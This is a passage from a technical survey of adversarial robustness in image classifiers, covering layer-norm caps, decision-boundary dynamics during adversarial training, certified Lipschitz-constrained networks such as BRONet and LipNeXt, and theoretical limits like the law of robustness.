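The local measurements don't show how adversarial training affects global bounds, which depend on the size of each layer's weights. Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training: PGD training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which encourages similar logits for an image and its attacked version. They then computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer, which for a convolution is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one output channel's kernel.

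The robust networks' layer norms were comparable to those of ordinary networks, or larger. They were especially large in the robust ResNet and SENet, even though these networks were much more accurate under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. Adversarial training can evidently make a network robust without making its layer norms small.

These norms are a poor guide to the exact global constant, which can be zero even when the layer norms are large, as Liang and Huang also prove. Standard ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each convolution, so the convolution norms alone don't determine the product bound. The experiment shows that the norms used in the bound stay large after adversarial training, but it doesn't show that the function is steep.

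A separate proof shows that a robust function can be steep. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, neural networks with perfect robust accuracy at ε can have arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. Robustness at ε restricts a network's output only within ε of the data, so the output can change arbitrarily fast in the remaining gap between classes.

For example, a classifier for two classes labeled 1 and 2 could output a single number and predict the nearest label. Consider a function that equals the correct label around every example but rises from 1 to 101 and back within a hundredth of a unit somewhere in the gap between the classes. A sufficiently large network can approximate this function to within 0.4 everywhere. The network's predictions near the data are all correct, but its output must climb by at least 99.2 over a distance of less than 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is above 9,900.

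Rescaling alone would prove the claim for ordinary logits, but not for Liang and Huang's single-output classifier, because it would change which label is nearest to the output. Their result concerns what is possible for a robust network and doesn't show that training produces such spikes.

### Adding a cap on the layers

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, limited each layer's largest singular value, σ, during adversarial training. They estimated σ by power iteration and divided the layer's weights by max(1, σ/β), where β is the cap. With β = 1.6, this reduces a σ of 4 to 1.6 and leaves a σ of 1.2 unchanged.

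Their reason was generalisation. They proved upper bounds on the error under attack on new data. These bounds grow with the product of the layers' norms divided by the logit margin on the attacked training images. Up to constant factors, this ratio is the reciprocal of a certified radius computed with the product bound. A smaller ratio therefore gives both a larger certified radius and a smaller bound on the error, although the theorems assume smooth activations and so exclude ReLU.

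The cap was tested on 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, ten with ordinary training and 32 with adversarial training. With adversarial training, it improved test accuracy under attack in 27 cases and left it unchanged, to the nearest percentage point, in the other five. Some of the results with PGD training are below.

| Dataset and network | Norm of attack | Training accuracy, no cap → cap | Test accuracy, no cap → cap |
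|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ∞ | 98% → 62% | 48% → 56% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 100% → 85% | 78% → 81% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | ℓ2 | 100% → 100% | 96% → 96% |

In several cases training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose, as one would expect if the cap reduced overfitting. The absence of any losses in test accuracy is weaker evidence for the cap than it seems, because Farnia and colleagues chose β on 500 validation images and could choose to use no cap if it did harm. They also reported accuracy at the end of training, and stopping earlier without the cap might have achieved part of the gain.

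AlexNet with PGD training reached a validation accuracy of 48% with no method to reduce overfitting, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the cap.

Another run combined adversarial training with a cap based on an underestimate of each layer's norm. The estimate came from a common shortcut, which computes the norm of the convolution kernel after reshaping it into a matrix. This ignores that the kernel slides across the image and can amplify the same pixel several times. With the cap at 1.6, AlexNet's two convolutional layers had actual norms of 7.72 and 7.45, so their product was about 22 times as large as intended. Training accuracy rose to 100%, and validation accuracy fell from 60% to 55%. But Farnia and colleagues did not retune the cap for the shortcut, and a lower one might have made up much of the difference.

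### Do these findings conflict?

Liang and Huang found large norms in robust networks, while Farnia and colleagues made networks more robust by limiting norms. These findings can both be true because large norms don't prevent robustness on the training data, but limiting them may still help an overfitted network stay robust on new images. Liang and Huang never added a norm penalty to adversarial training, so their experiments don't test Farnia and colleagues' method.

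The results differ for ordinary training. Farnia and colleagues found that the cap made AlexNet harder to attack even without adversarial training. Liang and Huang tried weight decay, clipping of singular values, and penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The strongest setting of each lowered accuracy under attack on all four architectures at a radius of 1/255. ResNet's accuracy under attack fell from 37.0% to 20.0% with the strongest ℓ∞ penalty.

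Milder settings sometimes helped. Clipping ResNet's singular values at 1.5 raised its accuracy under attack to 43.2%. Against attacks of size 4/255 and above, accuracy was close to zero with every penalty.

Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Farnia and colleagues left out batch normalisation, which can undo a limit on the weights, and they chose the cap using validation data. Their attacks were also weaker than AutoAttack, so some of the apparent robustness might disappear under a stronger attack. A fair test would add a tuned cap to adversarial training on a modern network and evaluate it with AutoAttack. Liang and Huang suggest that small norms may be neither necessary nor effective, but until someone runs that test, only the claim that they may be unnecessary is well supported.

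### How far the boundary is from the data during training

Steepness measurements give only indirect evidence of where the boundary moves. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked the distance from 1,000 training and 1,000 test images to the boundary after each pass through the data. It estimated these distances with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation.

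In ordinary training, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary jumped after the first pass and then declined, even while test error was still falling. The average slope between an image and the boundary is the image's logit margin divided by its distance to the boundary, so if the logit margins grew while the distances shrank, the slope must have increased.

Mickisch and colleagues trained networks adversarially by replacing half of each batch with images attacked by PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary still fell slightly during training but stayed much larger than with ordinary training. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance rose a little and ended nearly twice as large as after ordinary training, although the attack used the ℓ∞ norm. The same architectures could therefore keep the boundary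 further away, which counts against the idea that ordinary training brings it closer because the networks lack capacity.

These distances are upper bounds on the true distances. When DeepFool failed to find a small change, the researchers added random noise to the image and tried again, which can increase the measured distance. If DeepFool works worse on adversarially trained networks, the true difference is smaller than the measured one. The adversarial experiments also covered only the two simplest datasets.

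Under both kinds of training, misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it kept shrinking, though the average does not show this. Training should shrink this distance, because the boundary has to cross a misclassified image before the network can classify it correctly. Once the boundary has crossed, the image is classified correctly but has a very small margin.

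### Moving toward points that need protection

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the boundary also moves toward many correctly classified images. They derived a formula for the speed at which an update moves the boundary away from an image:

speed = (rate at which the update raises the logit margin at the nearest boundary point) / (slope of the logit margin at that point).

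The logit margin is zero at the boundary, and its slope there is the length of its gradient with respect to the input. If an update raises the margin by 0.01 at the boundary point nearest an input, the boundary moves away from that input by about 0.002 when the slope is 5 and about 0.01 when the slope is 1. Backpropagation can compute the gradient at that point, so this calculation needs no Lipschitz estimate.

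Xu and colleagues applied the formula to a single update of PGD training on CIFAR-10, starting from two partly trained networks. One was trained ordinarily and had no robustness, and the other already had 42% accuracy under attack. Among correctly classified images closer to the boundary than the training attack's radius of 8/255, the update moved the boundary toward 28.8% in the ordinary network and 29.4% in the robust one, even though its gradient was computed on those images.

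This result covers only one batch, and later updates could reverse the movement. But it shows that an update that lowers the average loss under attack can also shrink the margins of individual examples.

One reason is that a fixed ε may be larger than an image's distance from the decision boundary. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) analysed this case. Suppose an image's logit margin falls with distance t as 3 − 10t, so the boundary is 0.3 away. An attack with ε = 0.5 reaches past the boundary, to where the logit margin is −2. Now suppose an update changes the logit margin to 1 − 5t, which halves the slope. The worst margin within 0.5 improves to −1.5, so the loss falls, but the image is less robust because the boundary is now only 0.2 away.

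If ε equals the image's distance to the decision boundary, an update that improves the worst logit margin within ε of the image can't bring the boundary closer. If ε is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on that distance. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the distance may shrink.

### Choosing ε for each point

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method Ding and colleagues propose, sets ε for each training image to its current distance from the boundary. It finds the distance by attack:

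1. Run PGD at the radius saved for this image the last time it came up, and keep the direction of the change it finds.
2. If the network still classifies the image correctly, search further out along that direction for the point where the prediction changes. If the network is already wrong, search closer in.
3. Save the length of the resulting change as the image's new ε, and train on the image at that distance if it is below a chosen maximum.

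The search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the crossing, so it needs only the network's predictions. For misclassified images, MMA uses the ordinary loss. For correctly classified images, it uses a weighted combination of the losses on the changed and clean images, because without the clean term the loss became so flat that PGD had trouble finding short changes.

The method overestimates the distance to the boundary whenever PGD picks a poor direction. This error is in the distance, not in a Lipschitz constant, and the method provides no certificate.

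Ding and colleagues estimated the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training at a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. PGD training left some images more than 2.5 from the boundary and many others almost on it.

MMA was also less sensitive to its settings than fixed-radius training. In the ℓ∞ experiments, fixed-radius training at 24/255 failed, with accuracy of about 10%, which is chance. MMA with a maximum of 32/255 reached 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% under attack at 8/255. Raising the fixed radius gradually from zero to 24/255 also avoided the failure and gave 58.4% clean accuracy, so the failure came partly from starting with a radius much larger than the margins.

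MMA improved the margins of the most vulnerable training images, but it was not the most robust method on test images. In the same experiments, TRADES reached 52.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. Xu and colleagues later compared the methods with AutoAttack on a larger network, where MMA reached 44.0% and plain adversarial training reached 53.2%. MMA scored lower at all five radii they tested.

They proposed their own method, DyART, which directly penalises small distances between images and the decision boundary. The penalty falls exponentially with distance, so the images nearest the boundary have the most influence. To save computation, DyART measures the distance to a smoothed boundary that always lies slightly closer to the image than the real one. When training started from the ordinary network, 15.3% of images within 4/255 of the boundary had shrinking margins under DyART, down from 29.2%.

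The effect on accuracy was modest. DyART reached 54.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 85.6% clean accuracy, compared with 53.2% and 85.7% for adversarial training. TRADES was slightly better at the two largest radii, 12/255 and 16/255. Conflicting movement of the boundary therefore seems to explain only a small part of adversarial training's shortcomings.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) provides the closest recent evidence that adversarial training lowers a Lipschitz constant. It studies optimisation algorithms that run for a fixed number of steps, with parameters learned as if each step were a layer of a network. Adversarial training gave one such algorithm a smaller Lipschitz constant than standard training did, even though the loss did not explicitly penalise the constant. This agrees with the direction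 of Yang and colleagues' result, but these algorithms have no classes or decision boundary.

Xu and Sivaranjani used their local bounds to compare a classifier with standard training to one trained with a penalty on the gradients of its outputs, at radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The penalised network had smaller bounds and failed less often under attack at every radius. These are upper bounds, so they complement Yang and colleagues' estimates, which are lower bounds. However, the penalised network was not adversarially trained.

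Other work limits steepness instead of using adversarial training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* does this with its penalty on sampled pairs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), two fully connected networks had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but attacks needed larger input changes to succeed against the one with constrained weights.

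None of these papers measures layer norms in adversarially trained classifiers or adds a Lipschitz penalty to adversarial training. They are consistent with the finding that robust networks tend to be flatter near the data, but they neither confirm nor contradict the older results on norms and caps.

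## How much of the remaining accuracy cost comes from loose bounds?

A network trained for certification usually has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one. Some of its correct predictions also fail under attack, and some of those that survive the attack have no certificate. A better certificate for the same weights can only help with this last group. True robust accuracy is never above attack accuracy, so a perfect certificate could add at most the difference between attack accuracy and certified accuracy.

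### Dividing the cost for one network

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports all three accuracies for BRONet-M, a network with 37 million parameters. Most of its layers use a matrix of the form W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is learned. This matrix reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves length for any V and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The paper uses AutoAttack and ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

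| Dataset | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Clean minus attack | Attack minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 81.1% | 76.1% | 69.9% | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.282 | 81.1% | 69.7% | 55.3% | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 81.1% | 62.6% | 40.4% | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 54.3% | 47.3% | 40.0% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 41.0% | 36.3% | 29.2% | 4.7 | 7.1 |

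An ordinary ResNet-18 in *LiST* had a clean accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10. BRONet-M's certified accuracy at 0.141 is about 23 points lower. Lower clean accuracy accounts for 12 of those points, adversarial examples that AutoAttack found account for 5, and the certificate accounts for at most 6. At 0.424, the gap is about 53 points, and the certificate accounts for at most 22 of them.

In the table, 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images are certified at a radius of 0.141, and almost the same share, 69.7%, withstand AutoAttack at 0.282. At that point in the distribution, the certified radius is roughly half the distance at which AutoAttack begins to succeed.

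An overestimated constant probably explains less than half of this shortfall. Losch and colleagues found that, in several networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound was at most about 1.35 times the network's true constant. If BRONet-M is similar, using its exact constant would lengthen its certificates from half the attack distance to about two thirds. The remaining third would have other causes, such as the score changing more slowly around most images than at its steepest point, or the attack missing closer adversarial examples.

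This division can't show how the bound affected training. In the experiments with local bounds and LipLT, a tighter bound during training raised clean accuracy as well, and measurements on a finished network can't reveal such a gain. Some of the 12-point gap in clean accuracy may therefore come from the bound, but the two networks' differences in architecture, loss and size could also contribute.

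### The best deterministic results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to report the highest certified accuracies for deterministic ℓ2 certificates. Its optimiser keeps the network's weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, instead of adding an update to it. In two dimensions exp(A) is a rotation, and rotating an orthogonal matrix leaves it orthogonal.

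For small updates, LipNeXt approximates the exponential by I + A + A²/2, which takes much less computation. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. After each pass through the data, the method removes the accumulated error by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt has no convolutions in its main blocks. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels, which also preserves the length of small changes.

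Every step in these blocks preserves length, so their exact Lipschitz constant is 1, the same as the estimate. Any looseness in the bound for the whole network must therefore come from how the first and last layers combine with these blocks.

The table gives results at a radius of 0.141. The extra data are images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | Certified |
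|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
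| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt has almost the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-18, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself force a 12-point loss. The comparison favors LipNeXt, which is far larger and was trained with extra data. An unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably exceed 93%.

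LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy on ImageNet depends on the comparison. It leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses extra data. With two million generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt using less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's lead is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier design with 51 million parameters.

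*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy, but its network uses random numbers in its computations, so its results aren't directly comparable with deterministic ones.

### Comparison with adversarial training

*LiST* compares adversarial training with Lipschitz-constrained training on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% under attack. The most robust constrained network in the comparison reached 76.9% and 53.0%.

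BRONet-M comes closer. Its accuracy under attack falls by about 7 points each time the radius increases by 0.141. Continuing that trend from 62.6% at 0.424 gives about 59% at 0.5, which is three points below the PGD-trained network. Its clean accuracy is six points lower. The 59% figure is only an extrapolation, because Lai and colleagues report no result at 0.5 and *LiST* reports no adversarial training results at BRONet's radii.

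Hu and colleagues report no attack accuracy for LipNeXt, so we can't divide its accuracy loss in the same way. Its largest CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.424, so its true robust accuracy at that radius is at least 55.8%. The PGD-trained network's 61.9% is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy at 0.5. But that network is a ResNet-18 trained without extra data, and larger networks trained on generated images are probably much more robust.

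### More parameters or more images?

LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound is 1 at every network size, so its scaling experiments separate the effect of capacity from the effect of the estimate. Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth also helped up to 64 layers, but increasing it to 128 did not improve certified accuracy. On this dataset, too little capacity clearly accounted for part of the lost accuracy.

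On CIFAR-10, extra parameters alone had mixed effects.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, extra data | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

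Making the network four times as large raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training data for the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. Doubling the network's size again mostly improved clean accuracy.

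BRONet also gained from extra data. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at a radius of 0.141 and by 12.0 points at 0.424. Some of that gain may have come from other changes, since Lai and colleagues also removed weight decay and quadrupled the batch size. Their ImageNet experiment is better controlled, because weight decay was already absent and the total batch size stayed at 1,024. Adding generated images in that experiment raised clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 0.141 by about three points each.

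In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that data is the main limit. They prove that some problems have a perfectly robust classifier and are easy to learn without robustness, yet are almost impossible to learn robustly from a given number of examples.

In their construction, every input has many large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature equal to δ or −δ. The sign of the tiny feature gives the label. The large features also determine the label, but through a randomly chosen function, so the labels for some combinations give no information about the labels for others.

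A classifier that uses only the tiny feature is always right, but an attack of size δ can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier must therefore predict the label from the combination of large features. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and a learner can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. Neither a better bound nor a larger network can solve this problem, because the training examples don't contain the missing labels.

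Photographs are not random functions, so the theorem doesn't show how much data CIFAR-10 needs. But Prach and Lampert report that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found that a classifier could reach good ordinary accuracy using only directions that contain a tiny share of the variation in the images. A robust classifier can't rely on such directions, because a small change to the input can overwrite them. This helps explain why learning can be hard even when the classes are well separated, as Yang and colleagues found them to be.

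Prach and Lampert also found that robust architectures could fit the training images robustly, which is evidence against limited capacity being the main cause of the accuracy loss on these small datasets. But Hu and colleagues say that Lipschitz-based models often underfit even CIFAR-100. The LipNeXt experiments suggest that the role of capacity depends on the dataset. More parameters helped at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, while on CIFAR-10 a larger network improved certificates at the larger radii only with more data.

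Capacity also depends on which layers a designer can use. An ordinary attention layer, the main component of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The constraint therefore excludes a successful family of architectures, which may explain some of the clean accuracy gap on large datasets.

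### Optimisation and the loss

Even if a constrained network can represent a good classifier, gradient descent may fail to find it. Lai and colleagues tested this indirectly by varying the method used to control the Lipschitz constants of the main convolutional layers in one architecture, while keeping the loss and generated images the same. Across seven methods, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3% at a radius of 0.141, and clean accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.2%. Because of memory limits, some versions had as few as two of these layers while others had twelve, so even this small range may overstate the effect of the method.

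LipNeXt stabilises training by periodically correcting its matrices to keep them orthogonal and by averaging recent updates. Removing either method lowered certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points. These experiments suggest that the choice among current methods for optimising under the constraint matters little on CIFAR-10, but they don't rule out a difficulty that all of the methods share.

The loss also makes little difference once it is reasonably well tuned. Lai and colleagues trained the same small network with orthogonal layers using cross-entropy and then BRONet's logit annealing loss, which puts less weight on images with large margins. Logit annealing raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 from 62.1% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 28.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. A badly scaled loss can reduce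 accuracy much more. In experiments by Béthune and colleagues, changing the temperature alone moved clean accuracy by more than 20 points.

Lai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why constrained networks struggle to achieve large margins. They prove that the training loss on margins is at least the test error minus a term that grows with the network's complexity, and they bound that complexity using L. A small L should therefore keep the training loss from falling too far.

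The bound seems too loose to explain results on CIFAR-10. It limits the complexity to L times the average length of an image, divided by the required margin. An image with 3,072 values of 0.5 has a length of about 28, so if L and the margin are both 1, the limit for such images is also about 28. The theorem then guarantees only that the loss is above some negative number, which is already true because the loss is between 0 and 1.

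### The law of robustness

A limit on the exact Lipschitz constant would remain even with a perfect estimate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved such a limit in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its exact constant must satisfy, roughly,

L ≥ constant × √(nd/p).

The result omits logarithmic factors and requires three assumptions. The labels must contain noise that can't be predicted from the inputs. The network's output can't change too sharply as its parameters change, and the parameters can't be extremely large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them. For example, on points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in a high dimension d, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically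 varies by only about L/√d.

The formula's derivation starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. Its values vary so little that the probability of it following the random errors in n labels to some fixed degree a is only about exp(−a²nd/L²).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, eᵖ must be large enough to offset the tiny probability that any single smooth function does. This requires p to be at least about a²nd/L², which rearranges to the law. Fitting noise smoothly therefore takes many parameters because the network must be able to represent an enormous number of smooth functions.

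For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. √(nd/p) falls from about 55 with 50,000 parameters to 1 with 154 million. BRONet and LipNeXt have parameter counts in this range, but 154 million isn't a precise threshold because the formula has an unspecified constant and the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The law applies to the exact Lipschitz constant L, so it holds however accurately L is estimated. If a network has too few parameters to fit the noise smoothly, a tighter bound only gives a more accurate measure of how steep the network is.

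A network can learn the predictable part of the labels without fitting the noise, so the law doesn't imply that an accurate classifier must be steep. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth function. The law is therefore consistent with the benefit of larger networks, but it doesn't show that noisy labels cause the accuracy cost on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### From smooth fitting to robust generalisation

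Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, which concerns whether a low loss on attacked training examples implies a low loss on attacked new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for squared loss and inputs in a bounded region, without assuming isoperimetry.

They first show that fitting noise smoothly creates a gap between the two losses. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.25, but the network's average squared error on its training examples is only 0.04. If L is 1 and an attack can move each input by up to 0.1, it can change each prediction by at most 0.1. The loss on attacked training examples is then at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. On new examples, the noise alone makes the expected loss at least 0.25. The gap is therefore at least 0.16, even though the network is smooth and robust on its training examples.

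More and colleagues then ask how large L must be for a function to fit the noise. When they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same order as in earlier work without attacks. This is a weak requirement for images, because n^(1/d) is only about 1.004 with 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions.

They get a different result when they consider only functions with a small loss under attack. The lower bound on L then depends on the attack radius and on √(r/n), where r is an upper limit on the average square of that loss. The number of parameters doesn't appear directly, and More and colleagues note that a bound that depends on it requires further assumptions, such as isoperimetry.

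It's unclear whether this second bound is informative for image classifiers. It is positive only if the training error is below the noise variance by more than a sum that includes 2C·n^(−1/d), where C is a constant that the paper doesn't calculate. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is almost 1, so this term is about 2C. The labels lie between −1 and 1, so the noise variance can't exceed 1, and the condition can hold only if C is below about 0.5. The paper reports no experiments and leaves the extension from squared loss to cross-entropy for future work.
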